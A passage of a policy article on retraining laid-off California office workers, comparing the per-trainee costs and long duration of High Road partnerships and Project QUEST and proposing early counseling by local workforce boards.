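California has most of the pieces, but an office worker will rarely find them in one program. High Road partnerships come closest to combining them. Their April 2026 grants averaged about $4,000 per trainee, while Project QUEST cost about $14,400 per person in 2022 dollars, and San Antonio Report gives a later figure of $16,244. At $14,400 per person, the entire $18 million in this year's budget for workforce training and development would cover only about 1,250 people.

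The length of training would be another obstacle for the San Jose agent. Project QUEST served people for 23 months on average, far longer than a regular unemployment claim lasts. She would need a training extension, savings or a part-time job, and even an extension might not cover the whole course. A program that paid tuition but didn't help with rent would lose many of the students it had carefully selected.

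Counseling is the cheapest part for the state to improve, and the national trial provides direct evidence for it. In the Blueprint, the state could ask every local board to give laid-off office workers an early meeting with someone who knows which nearby employers are hiring, which credentials they accept and when to apply for a training extension. Boards could start before the state finishes the Blueprint, since federal law already lets them spend job center money on this help.
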